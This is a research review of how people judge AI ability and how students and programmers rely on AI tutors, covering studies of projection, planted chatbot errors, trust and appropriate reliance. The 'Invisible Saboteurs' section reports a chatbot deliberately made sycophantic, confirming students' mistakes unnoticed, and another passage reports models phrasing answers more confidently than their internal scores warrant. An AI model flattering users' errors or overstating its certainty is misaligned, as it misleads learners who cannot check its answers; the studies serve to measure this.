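Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer an explanation for how people form these beliefs. They suggest that people judge an AI as an examiner judges a pupil. The pupil has a single level of ability, and each question has a level of difficulty. Failing an easy question is strong evidence of low ability, and solving a hard one is strong evidence of high ability. This works for people, but with AI, users may put the wrong difficulty into the calculation. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person perceives for the AI as

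λδ_H + (1 − λ)δ_A

where δ_H is the question's difficulty for humans, δ_A is its difficulty for the AI, and λ is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. At λ = 1, the person assumes that whatever is hard for people is equally hard for the AI.

They tested this with 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school maths test. Online participants answered 67% correctly on average, and each question's human difficulty was the share of them who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly, and its accuracy was unrelated to human difficulty. That version is long superseded, but it was useful for this test because anyone who expected a relationship was projecting human difficulty onto the AI.

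In the first experiment, 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered particular questions correctly, and 222 others did the same for a randomly chosen person. Each participant tried the questions first. Estimates for ChatGPT averaged 80%, very close to its true accuracy. But they fell from about 90% on the easiest questions to 65% on the hardest, while its true accuracy stayed about the same. A student who expected an AI tutor to follow the same pattern might check only the harder half of its answers and miss half of its errors.

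Participants' estimates fell half as steeply with difficulty for ChatGPT as for a random person. This may be because they thought ChatGPT was better at maths, not because they thought it was less like a person. When Dreyfuss and Raux kept only the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about the random person, the two slopes were nearly the same. People seem to have expected ChatGPT to perform like someone who is very good at maths.

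Participants then saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one more question and revised an earlier estimate for a hard question. As predicted, a success raised estimates more if the question they had just seen was hard for humans, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy. The fitted relationship implies that a success on one of the hardest questions raised estimates by about 13 percentage points more than a success on one of the easiest. For failures, the difference was only about 5 points.

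### All or nothing

Projection can also prevent people from using an AI only for what it does well. If an AI beats people at hard problems, someone who projects fully concludes that it has more ability than they do and must beat them at easy problems too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, in their model, such a person never settles on using the AI for only hard problems or only easy ones, even when that would be best. Not using it at all is always stable, because someone who never uses the AI sees no evidence of what it can do.

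In the second experiment, participants assigned 60 maths problems, one at a time, to either an AI or a random person, and saw after each one whether the answer was right. The AI was right on 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while people were right on 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. Participants then chose who should do ten more problems of each kind. Giving the hard problems to the AI and the easy ones to people would get 72% right on average, compared with 66% for giving the AI everything.

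For 59 participants, the AI was "Morgan", which had a humanlike logo and typed out its answers. For another 58, it was a "black box", described without any human traits. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI everything and 55% made the best choice, compared with 15% and 73% in the black box group. Most chatbots are presented more like Morgan, with a name and a conversational manner.

People also expected less of the black box from the start, but the difference in how many gave it everything remained after Dreyfuss and Raux controlled for this. The improvement in choices is less certain. In an earlier run with 309 people, fewer also gave the black box everything, but people who saw it were no more likely to make the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux suspect that many participants misjudged which problems were hard for people, so they labelled the two sets "grade school" and "high school" in the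 second run.

### Errors that no person would make

People also react to how strange an error is. Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website that answers each question by choosing from a stock of answers approved by people. When Dewey fails, it gives a good answer to the wrong question. The researchers searched its records for pairs of failures where two parents had asked the same thing in different words. In one pair, both parents asked which car seat to buy, but one got advice on where in the car to install the seat and the other got advice on brands of baby food. Other parents had rated the two answers equally useless, but they had considered the first a much more reasonable misunderstanding.

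In the experiment, 905 current or expecting parents saw the chatbot give three useful answers and then fail twice. For 454 of them, the failures were stranger, and this group lost more confidence in the chatbot. Their estimates of its accuracy fell 80% more than the other group's, and their trust fell 75% more. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a list of parenting articles, 39% of them chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Within three weeks, 1.3% of them (about 6 people) had used it, compared with 3.3% of the others (about 15 people). This last difference was statistically significant, but the numbers of users were small.

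The same chatbot produced both kinds of failure, and users found most of its answers helpful. An absurd error may discourage a student from using a tutor that is usually right, while a plausible one may barely lower the student's trust, even though a beginner is more likely to believe it.

Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection a bias. A new user has little else to go on, and learning about an AI one task at a time would be slow. Projection can even be a good guide. In *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the results of scientific experiments, models were more accurate on questions that human experts rated as easier and more feasible. The models' own ratings predicted their accuracy less well. A beginner's sense of difficulty may be less informative than an expert's, though.

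Projection also misleads people when success at one task seems to imply success at another but doesn't. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the example of a model that can define metaphor but can't reliably say which texts contain one, a pattern that Mancoridis and colleagues named "potemkin understanding". A student who gets a correct definition of an ordinal variable from a tutor might therefore be too quick to trust the tutor to identify one. Newer models still fail in ways that are hard to foresee, and in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) call people's intuitions about how AI performance carries over between tasks "dramatically off the mark".

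### Do easy errors put people off?

If people expect an AI to struggle with the same tasks humans do, its errors on easy tasks should discourage them more than its errors on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 American adults in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* and found little sign of it in how much people were willing to pay for an AI tool.

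Participants watched the tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. It failed on one, three or five, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves and earning 50 cents for each success. The rules made it best to bid the amount they expected to earn, so someone who thought the tool had a 60% chance of success should bid 30 cents.

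People who saw one, three and five errors bid 27, 24 and 21 cents on average. If they had expected the tool to succeed as often as in the demonstration, they would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Some caution made sense, because their own instructions might be worse than those in the demonstration. But they also responded much less to the error rate, with bids falling by 6 cents between one error and five instead of 20.

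Bids averaged 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The true difference could still plausibly be about 3 cents, as large as the effect of going from one error to three. Some people may also have learned the pattern and bid low for simple diagrams and high for complex ones, which would not show in the average. On a questionnaire, expectations of AI did fall slightly more after easy errors. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones.

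Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept unhumanlike errors if the pattern is clear. People readily rely on a calculator, for example, even though it is nothing like a person, because they know what it can do. In the researchers' experiment, the pattern was easy to see because the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty and the errors came together at one end. A tutor's errors are scattered among questions on many topics, and a student may not notice them. The experiment suggests that beliefs about AI may not carry over fully into decisions to use it. It doesn't contradict Dreyfuss and Raux's finding about beliefs, and it isn't a direct replication of their study, which asked about individual maths questions.

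### Expectations set before the first question

What people hear about a model can affect their opinion of it even after they have used it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each used one of six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5 or three versions of Claude up to Claude Sonnet 4. An introductory page described the model either accurately, as a stronger model or as a weaker one. Each participant then used the model to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and make up funny acronyms.

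Before starting the tasks, people who had read the overstated description rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the understated one. The gap narrowed after the three tasks but did not close. The quality of the work depended on the model's real capability, not on the description. Changes in people's opinions were linked to whether the model had met expectations and to how confident people felt working with it, but had no significant link to the quality of the work.

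The description also affected how much people took from the model. In the acronym task, people who expected a stronger model wrote entries about twice as close to its wording as people who expected a weaker one did. The description had its largest effect on how people worked in this task, the only one without a target or set requirements for judging the result. However, this task also always came last. A student who can check answers against a key may therefore be less swayed by a first impression than one who asks for help with open-ended writing.

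### What models know and what users think they know

Students judge each answer partly by how it is written, but in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' wording was a much poorer guide to which answers were right than their internal confidence scores. For GPT-3.5, people's confidence differed from the model's accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better, though this was a self-rating, not a test of their knowledge.

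A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations and whether they said the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer. Explanations were long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), brief, or limited to the answer and the statement of confidence. The longer the explanation, the more people believed it. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest, both close to chance. A tutor that explains everything at length may therefore gain students' trust without helping them judge whether its answers are right.

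Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why models write more confidently than their internal scores warrant. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer detailed answers. A model may also produce an answer first and then generate the text that best supports it. The study did not test either explanation.

People trusted answers less when the explanations expressed uncertainty. The researchers used this to simulate a model whose wording matches its internal confidence, by keeping only people's responses to explanations where the two matched. Calibration and discrimination both improved. But on the multiple-choice questions, where people also had to choose an answer themselves, their accuracy did not improve, because they could better recognise when the model was probably wrong but didn't know enough to find the right answer.

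## Do learners reject wrong answers and accept correct ones?

Often they don't. In studies of school and university subjects, adult learners have accepted more than half of an AI's wrong answers, and some have ignored more than a third of its right ones. Learners who know more about the subject are better at spotting errors. It is less clear how much harm an undetected error does, and two experiments from 2025 seem at first to have opposite results.

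### Planted errors in a statistics lesson

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for an introductory statistics lesson like those on online course platforms. They programmed it to make specific factual errors about the lesson's topic. The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and asked the chatbot for help when they wanted it. They could also use an online textbook and search engines. They could report a problem with a button under each response, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage reports.

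Stevens Institute of Technology, Tiffany Li's university, reports in *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) that learners in the study had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. Learners who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no errors. Undetected errors also lowered learners' belief in their own ability to succeed.

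Learners probably resisted more errors than they reported. If the 15% who reported an error had done as well as they would have without it, and everyone else had got the problem wrong, accuracy would have fallen to about 10%. It fell less than that, so some learners must have noticed an error and said nothing, solved the problem without the chatbot, or believed the error and still reached the right answer. Even so, the errors seem to have made learners miss at least half of the problems they would otherwise have got right. The study was a quasi-experiment, without full random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but such differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 30 percentage points or more.

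Learners could easily check responses with the textbook and search engines, but many saw no reason to. Some checked a response only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This works for someone who knows statistics, but a beginner may have no belief that conflicts with the error, or may hold a misconception that the error confirms. Others, especially those new to the topic, assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did. Learners who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often. Distrust may have led them to check, or finding errors may have lowered their trust.

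People with less chatbot experience and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors, but accuracy fell most among women and among people who knew less statistics. Li suggests that instructors introduce such chatbots when students are preparing for a test, rather than when they are first learning a concept. This would protect beginners from errors they can't recognise, but withhold help when they need it most. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) have since tested shorter and less confident answers as another remedy.

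### Learning from feedback that was always wrong

Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (*When LLMs Hallucinate*, 2025) found that learners could benefit from feedback even when every piece of it contained an error. They randomly assigned 252 people to four groups, who all worked on the same 12 maths problems on an adaptive learning platform. Three groups received feedback from a language model, with errors in none, half or all of it. The fourth received no feedback. In each lesson, learners answered the same two questions before and after the problems, and the researchers measured learning as the change in score.

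Learners who received accurate feedback improved significantly more than those who received none, and so did learners whose feedback always contained errors. The latter group also spent more time on the problems and reported more confusion. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and so thought harder. Learners' accuracy ratings fit this explanation, since those whose feedback contained more errors rated it less accurate. The usefulness ratings don't help test it, because the published abstract reports both that learners found feedback that always contained errors the most useful and that usefulness declined as errors increased.

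The results conflict less than they seem to, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Li and colleagues compared a chatbot that made errors with one that didn't, while the surprising result in the maths experiment comes from comparing wrong feedback with no feedback. A flawed explanation could easily be worse than a correct one but better than no explanation.

The kind of error may matter too. Maths feedback can contain an error and still be mostly sound. If a tutor sets up an equation correctly and then writes 7 × 8 = 54, the learner can still see the method and can find the slip by redoing the calculation. Li and colleagues planted false statements about the concepts learners were there to study, and a learner can't check a false statement about what a p-value means by redoing a calculation. This explanation is plausible but untested, and Steinbach and colleagues call for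 research that separates types of error.

Using the same questions before and after the lesson is a weakness, because people may do better the second time simply from having had longer to think about them. That can't fully explain the result, since the group without feedback had the same advantage and improved less. But learners who improve on questions they have already seen may not do better on new ones.

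Learners may also have found feedback that was always wrong easier to deal with than feedback that was wrong half the time. After a few bad explanations, people in the all-wrong group could stop relying on the feedback and solve the problems alone, while those in the half-wrong group had to judge each explanation. The half-wrong group showed no significant gain over the group without feedback. If that pattern is real, it is a problem for tutoring, because actual tutors mix right and wrong answers. But a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another don't show that the groups differ. With about 63 people in each, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more.

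The statistics experiment is probably the better guide for a student with an ordinary AI tutor. Its learners faced specific errors from a chatbot they had little reason to doubt, and could choose when to ask it and whether to check its answers. The maths experiment is a reason not to assume that every error does the same damage.

### What prior knowledge does

In the maths experiment too, learners with more prior knowledge, as measured by the first test, were better at recognising wrong feedback. But prior knowledge made no detectable difference to how the feedback affected their learning, so recognising an error and benefiting from the lesson may be partly separate.

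Children can also spot errors in work they are able to do. In *When the Robotic Maths Tutor is Wrong*, Helal, Holthaus and colleagues had 77 primary school pupils in Years 3 to 5 (roughly ages 7 to 10) interact with Pepper, a humanoid robot that used ChatGPT to answer maths questions. Most pupils in every year group could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Pupils who answered the maths questions correctly themselves were better at it.

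These children seem to have done much better than the adults in the statistics lesson, and the subject is a likely reason. A child who can do a sum can check the robot's answer against their own, which an adult still learning what a statistical term means can't do. The children were also taking part in a study of whether they could identify mistakes, whereas the adults had to notice errors while concentrating on something else, which is closer to how students use a tutor.

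A test on familiar material can therefore make students look better at catching errors than they are in ordinary use. Suppose a student catches 90% of the tutor's errors on problems they can solve and 20% on problems they can't. On a class test where the student can solve four problems in five, they catch 76% of the errors. When working alone, the same student asks mostly about problems they can't solve. If these make up four questions in five, they catch 34%.

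Being able to do the problem helps learners judge answers, but that is different from feeling knowledgeable about the topic. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who rated their own knowledge highly were no better at judging the models' answers. None of these studies gave extra knowledge to randomly chosen learners, so related traits, such as attention or general ability, may explain part of the apparent benefit.

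### Giving up "I don't know"

Before accepting or rejecting an answer, a student can admit to not knowing. In the July news report *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, Constantin (2026) wrote that access to AI advice cut people's willingness to do this from 44% to 3%, while accuracy fell from 27% to 9% and confidence rose from 30% to 76%.

These figures all come from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), but from different experiments. The fall from 44% to 3% occurred in one experiment with 310 people, and the confidence figures come from another with 812. The accuracy figures pool several groups who had no money at stake.

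The researchers chose their questions so that the model's advice would be wrong. They asked online participants about six small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, because text on the internet seldom mentions such details. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, got the answers wrong almost every time. The researchers recorded three of its answers to each question and, in all but the first experiment, showed participants one of these at random. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others, so people using a leading model would have received better advice.

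The table gives the share of questions people declined to answer when no money was at stake. The last three experiments also had groups who could win or lose money, and the participant counts include those groups.

| Experiment | People | How the advice appeared | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | Live, on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 310 | Recorded, on request | 44% | 3% |
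| 2 | 812 | Recorded, on request | 17% | 1% |
| 3 | 843 | Recorded, on request | 32% | 2% |
| 4 | 853 | Recorded, shown automatically | 35% | 1% |

The drop occurred in every experiment, but the headline result comes from the one with the highest starting point. The low starting point in experiment 2 may be due to its confidence question, which could have encouraged people to guess.

Bad advice replaced right answers as well as filling gaps in people's knowledge. In experiment 4, participants without AI or money at stake got 27% of the questions right, declined 35% and got 38% wrong. With the advice on screen, they got 7% right, declined 1% and got 92% wrong. Of the 54-percentage-point rise in wrong answers, 34 points replaced an "I don't know" and 20 replaced a right answer. Confidence rose even though accuracy fell. In experiment 2, people without AI rated their confidence at 30 out of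 100 on average and got 28% right, so they were well calibrated. With AI, they rated it at 76 and got 10% right.

People were somewhat more careful when money was at stake. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In experiment 3, where they were reminded of this before every question, people with access to AI declined 8% of the time instead of 2%, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. They also asked for advice less often. But at those rates they lost about 6 cents per question, compared with half a cent for people who had no AI.

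Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was nearly always wrong, but that judges people by the outcome. Participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the model, and someone who has found chatbots right about most facts has good reason to follow one about a film. The experiments show that people can become very sure of an answer without any way to tell whether it is right. Marcoccia and colleagues say the effect of usually correct advice remains untested. The participants also weren't trying to learn anything. For a student, "I don't know" is often the cue to open the textbook or ask a teacher, so losing that response could do more harm than one wrong answer.

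### Students who ignored ChatGPT

This readiness to follow advice is unusual. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that in earlier research, people typically moved only about a third of the way towards another person's advice, which was less than they should have. Some students have been similarly cautious with ChatGPT.

The conversations that Zheng and colleagues coded came from a study programme at an American university in autumn 2023. For eight weeks, students worked through problems in groups. Then, for the first 30 minutes of their sessions in weeks 9 to 11, GPT-4 replaced their human partners while they took short quizzes in maths, physics, chemistry, economics and public health. The researchers assigned 216 students to use GPT-4, but 34 never did. Of the other 182, 87 had only one conversation with it, though each student had about three questions.

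Zheng and colleagues conclude that students relied little on the AI and did not over-rely on it. Students ignored correct, relevant advice and got the question wrong in 46 conversations, and followed wrong advice and got it wrong in 13. But GPT-4 was wrong in only 56 of the 315 conversations, so students had far fewer chances to accept an error. The table regroups the published counts by the quality of the response.

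| ChatGPT's response | Conversations | Student followed it | Right when followed | Right when not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and relevant | 212 | 131 (62%) | 65 of 131 | 35 of 81 |
| Right but not relevant | 47 | 2 (4%) | 1 of 2 | 6 of 45 |
| Wrong | 56 | 30 (54%) | 17 of 30 | 9 of 26 |

Students followed 54% of the wrong responses and rejected 38% of the right and relevant ones, so over-reliance and under-reliance were both common. They followed right and relevant advice only slightly more often than wrong advice, and there were so few wrong responses that the difference could easily be due to chance. Students used ChatGPT little overall, but that did not mean they were picking out its good answers.

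These counts may be somewhat inaccurate, because a language model did most of the coding of whether responses were right, relevant and followed, and it agreed with human coders in a little over 85% of test cases. Mislabelled conversations may make up a good part of the small "wrong" group, which could explain the odd result that students who followed wrong advice reached the right answer 17 times out of 30. Students may also have been less willing to use the tool because it was new to them and had just replaced people they were used to working with.

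Most commonly, in 66 conversations, students followed correct advice and still got the question wrong, which is neither over-reliance nor under-reliance. One student asked how heat relates to entropy, a measure of disorder in physics, and ChatGPT correctly gave the formula ΔS = Q/T, where T is temperature. The student divided by 20 instead of 293, apparently because they left the temperature in degrees Celsius when the formula needs kelvins. Half of all the students' attempts to use correct and relevant advice failed. More trust in ChatGPT would not have helped these students, who needed to know how to use its advice.

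### Tutors who overrode correct judgments

Teaching experience can also lead people to reject correct advice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise names something specific that the student did and credits effort over talent, so "good job" doesn't qualify. After a short training module on this, everyone judged sets of 20 examples, some without help and some with verdicts from GPT-4, which were right 80% of the time. The table compares judgments made without AI with those made with its verdict but no explanation.

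| | Trained tutors | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments right without AI | 70% | 71% |
| Judgments right with AI | 70% | 74% |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 66% | 76% |
| Right verdicts rejected | 21% | 13% |

Tutors were less willing than online participants to accept the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. Chen and colleagues describe this as experts relying too little and novices too much. But the tutors, who were 22 years old on average, were no better than the online participants at doing the task without AI or at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Sensitivity, a signal-detection measure of that second ability, was 0.41 for the tutors and 0.42 for the online participants when calculated from the average acceptance rates.

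That reluctance made them less accurate because the AI was better at the task than they were. Anyone who accepted every verdict would have been right 80% of the time. With a worse AI, reluctance would have helped. The verdicts raised the online participants' error rate by about 22 percentage points on examples the AI got wrong and lowered it by 9 points on examples it got right. If their behavior had stayed the same, the advice would have helped them only if the AI was right more than about 71% of the time. For the tutors, who gained less from correct verdicts, the threshold was about 76%.

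The over-reliance figures also include mistakes that people would have made anyway. Without AI, both groups misjudged just over half of the examples on which the AI was wrong. Seeing a wrong verdict raised the share to 66% for tutors and 76% for online participants, so most of the accepted errors could have happened without deference to the AI. The experiment may also have made the AI look more reliable than it was, because its first five verdicts in each set were always right.

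Teachers' judgments of praise aren't closely comparable to a student's judgments of a maths answer, but the result shows that scepticism isn't the same as expertise. A student who prides themselves on doubting the tutor may reject right and wrong answers alike.

### Correct solutions that students could not use

Some rejections that count as under-reliance are reasonable, as when pupils in *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* rejected methods they had not been taught. China's entrance exam for senior high school, the *Zhongkao*, gives credit for the working as well as the answer, so a valid method from outside the syllabus can lose marks. One pupil rejected a solution to a geometry problem because it used vectors, but was willing to reconsider the problem once the system switched to junior-high methods.

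Few pupils made the effort needed to get a usable version. During a 12-day trial, a group of 12 pupils opened the feature for follow-up questions after only 14 of 140 results. One said they gave up when a problem was too hard, because they weren't used to typing out the question again. Pupils also abandoned the tutor for reasons unrelated to the quality of its explanations. Some left after waiting 20 or 30 seconds, and one photographed question 5 on a worksheet and got a solution to question 4.

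Pupils sometimes looked at the tutor's final answer first, which teachers often see as a shortcut, but one pupil used it as a check. She had set up a graph problem correctly but made an arithmetic error, and comparing her answer with the tutor's helped her find it. She could do this because she had worked out her own answer independently, which many learners haven't. Even then, a mismatch doesn't show who is wrong, and the two answers may agree because both contain the same mistake.

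The study had only five people in its usability test and interviewed only ten pupils during the trial, so it can't show how often students reject correct answers for these reasons.

### When students use a source they don't trust

Students may also keep asking an AI they consider unreliable. In interviews, Pal and colleagues had eight computer science graduate students compare human and AI explanations of electrical engineering. Some explanations were correct and others contained common misconceptions. The students first saw them without source labels, then with correct labels and with the labels swapped.

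The students turned to AI more than to the teaching staff they trusted, partly to avoid being judged. They did so even though they doubted its maths and knew it made things up. One said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Another admitted to using it more than they probably should.

A larger study gives some support to this social explanation. Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, gave 27 introductory computer science students two tutoring sessions by text chat. The students believed one tutor was human and the other an AI, though the same person wrote the feedback in both sessions. Some said the supposed human made them work harder. Others felt pressure to avoid mistakes or worried about asking too many questions. The students' ratings of the two tutors did not differ significantly after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

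Pal and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance may operate independently in education, but their evidence is eight students' accounts of their own habits. The interviews also concern which source a student turns to, while the statistics experiment concerns what a learner does with an answer. Trust may have little influence on whether a student opens a chatbot late at night and still affect whether the student checks its reply. In the statistics experiment, learners who trusted the chatbot less reported more of its errors.

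## How do programming students and developers rely on AI?

Programming students can check an AI tutor's answer by running it, which most other learners can't do. A program with a missing bracket won't start, and if it adds up a column wrongly, the first run may show the error. Running the program takes seconds, and even a student who could not have written it can check it this way.

But running a program tests only the cases the student tries. A program that fails on 1% of possible inputs will pass 20 randomly chosen tests 82% of the time, and students tend to try a few obvious inputs rather than random ones. Security flaws are even harder to find this way. A login page that puts a visitor's input directly into a database command works normally for honest users but lets an attacker enter their own command. Testing can also miss a misread requirement. If a student thinks an assignment asks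 for the median when it asks for the mean, code that correctly computes the median will pass every test the student writes.

Code can also be correct in isolation but fit badly into the larger program or fail to meet its users' needs, as *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* points out. Programmers therefore need outside checks besides tests, such as written specifications and lists of possible attacks on the system. Without them, an AI's help can create false confidence. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, yet were more confident that their code was secure.

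### Predicting what a program prints

The largest of these studies of programming students, *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education* (Pitts, Rani and Mildort, 2026), asked 432 undergraduates at the University of Florida to predict the output of 14 short Python programs without running them. For each program, a chatbot recommended an answer and explained its reasoning. The researchers had prepared these recommendations in advance, making eight correct and putting a logical or syntax error in each of the other six. Students could also ask follow-up questions, which GPT-3.5 answered.

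The students accepted 86% of the misleading recommendations and rejected only 2.4% of the correct ones. Their appropriate reliance averaged 62%, not much better than the 57% they would have scored by accepting everything.

| | Correct advice accepted (of 8) | Misleading advice rejected (of 6) | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting everything | 8 | 0 | 57% |
| Students' average | 7.8 | 0.8 | 62% |
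| Perfect discrimination | 8 | 6 | 100% |

Students rejected only about one recommendation each, but about four in five of those rejections were of misleading advice. The students' overall accuracy (61%) implies that they gave the correct output about nine times in ten after rejecting misleading advice. They seem to have rejected advice mostly when they had worked out the answer for themselves.

Some students caught many more errors than others. Students' over-reliance had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, while luck alone would produce about 14 if every student had the same 86% chance of accepting each misleading recommendation.

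Students who trusted the chatbot more relied on it less appropriately (r = −0.42). Each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale went with a reliance score 3.7 percentage points lower, or about half a problem out of 14. Pitts and colleagues looked for a moderate level of trust that worked best, but found none. The decline became gentler at high levels but never reversed. More trust could hardly improve scores, because students rejected so little correct advice.

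Pitts and colleagues suggest that students who trusted the AI more examined its advice less carefully. But students rated their trust after the task, when those who had spotted errors had good reason to rate it lower, and that would produce the same correlation.

The link between trust and appropriate reliance was stronger among students with higher AI literacy (their self-rated understanding of AI systems and those systems' limits) and among those with a higher need for cognition (a tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking). Neither trait had a measurable link with appropriate reliance by itself. In the fitted model, among students with low trust, those with high AI literacy scored about 4 percentage points better than those with low AI literacy. This difference disappeared among students with high trust. The pattern for need for cognition was similar but slightly weaker.

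Pitts and colleagues think this suggests that even reflective students stop checking once they trust a system. Another possibility is that students who understand AI better adjust their trust more when they notice errors. Both effects are small, and neither would be statistically significant after a strict correction for the four traits the researchers tested.

In the study of 432 students, self-rated programming knowledge made no measurable difference to appropriate reliance, although an earlier pilot with 50 students had suggested it would. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (Pitts, Rani and colleagues, 2025) reported that in the pilot, appropriate reliance correlated with self-rated programming knowledge, confidence in programming and need for cognition at 0.33 to 0.37. In the larger study, the same correlations were between −0.04 and 0.04. The larger study is the better guide,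 but neither tested students' actual knowledge, which did help learners recognise wrong feedback in maths.

The 86% figure probably overstates the risk in ordinary programming. The task makes sense only if students read the code without running it, since running it would have printed the answer. The figure therefore shows how often they accept wrong advice without the main check that programming offers. Reliance scores also depend on how often the advice is wrong, which was 43% of the time here. With the same habits, these students would do better than someone who accepts all advice only if more than about 15% of it was wrong.

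### When the chatbot agrees with a mistake

Students who can run their code may still follow bad advice, because they can't tell from a poor result alone what caused it. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to fix two machine-learning programs, one that predicted income and one that predicted wine quality. Each contained four planted errors, such as training data with ten times as many examples of one category as of the other. Students could see how well the program performed as they changed it.

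The students had a different chatbot for each of the two programs. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, but the researchers had told one to be sycophantic, so it tended to confirm a student's mistaken ideas, while the other tended to correct them. Before asking for help, students wrote down what they thought was wrong with the code.

On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement in the program's predictions with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. They also became less sure of their mistaken beliefs after using the corrective chatbot, but their confidence did not fall measurably after using the sycophantic one.

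Students brought mistaken ideas to the sycophantic chatbot and the corrective one about equally often, and followed their advice about equally often. Yet they spent 47% of their working time over-relying on the sycophantic chatbot and only 3% on the corrective one. Over-reliance therefore depended heavily on the chatbot's replies. One student got code for an irrelevant fix and spent several exchanges trying to make it run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterwards.

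Half of the students noticed no difference between the chatbots. Another five noticed only things like formatting or tone, so 17 of the 24 (71%) missed the sycophancy. They rated the two chatbots as about equally helpful and reliable. Some students blamed themselves for the difference in results. One thought the sycophantic chatbot had done worse because of their own poor questions.

Correction didn't always work either. One student insisted that the income program could not be overfitting, which means learning quirks of the training data that don't apply to new cases. The corrective chatbot correctly said that it was, but the student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because of it.

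This experiment shows that sycophancy can do a lot of damage, but not how much it does in ordinary use. A separate model with access to the solutions identified students' misconceptions for both chatbots, so the corrective chatbot had an advantage over most tutors. The researchers also encouraged students to start from their own ideas, which gave the sycophantic chatbot more mistakes to endorse. Each session lasted only 10 to 15 minutes, but students might notice the difference over a whole course.

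### Students who struggled and students who sped up

Older AI tools could also mislead students without deliberate sycophancy. In *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) watched 21 students in a first programming course solve a problem with ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types. They tracked the students' eye movements and asked them to think aloud. The program had to read numbers until it received a zero, then report whether more of them were positive or negative.

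Eleven students worked without serious trouble, and some finished very quickly. The other ten struggled to keep track of their own problem-solving. For example, some solved the wrong problem or kept patching a program that needed a fresh start. Nine of these ten still finished within the 35-minute limit.

The students who struggled accepted about a third of Copilot's suggestions, compared with about a quarter for the others. But one student finished in five minutes while accepting 33%, and another needed 28 minutes while accepting 17%. Which suggestions students accepted mattered more than the share they accepted. Successful students usually had a plan and took the suggestions that fitted it.

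Passing a few tests can mislead students about whether their code is correct. In one case, Copilot suggested five separate variables for the input, and the student kept four because the example inputs had four numbers. The program worked on those examples but passed only 1 of 25 tests when the student submitted it, because it couldn't handle lists of other lengths.

Another student caught ChatGPT's mistake by testing the program. ChatGPT had said the program looked correct, but when the student ran it, it still didn't count negative numbers. ChatGPT identified the real fault, that the counters had no starting value, only after the student reported the problem.

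In an earlier version of the study, run before these tools existed, 11 of 31 students failed to solve the same problem in time, and they knew they had failed. With AI, nine of the ten who struggled submitted a working program. The researchers judged that most of the ten thought they understood more than they did. One student who had copied ChatGPT's entire program said, "I really don't understand code at all." Passing all 25 tests showed that the program worked, but not that the student could write the next one. This problem is separate from any loss of skill after AI-assisted coding.

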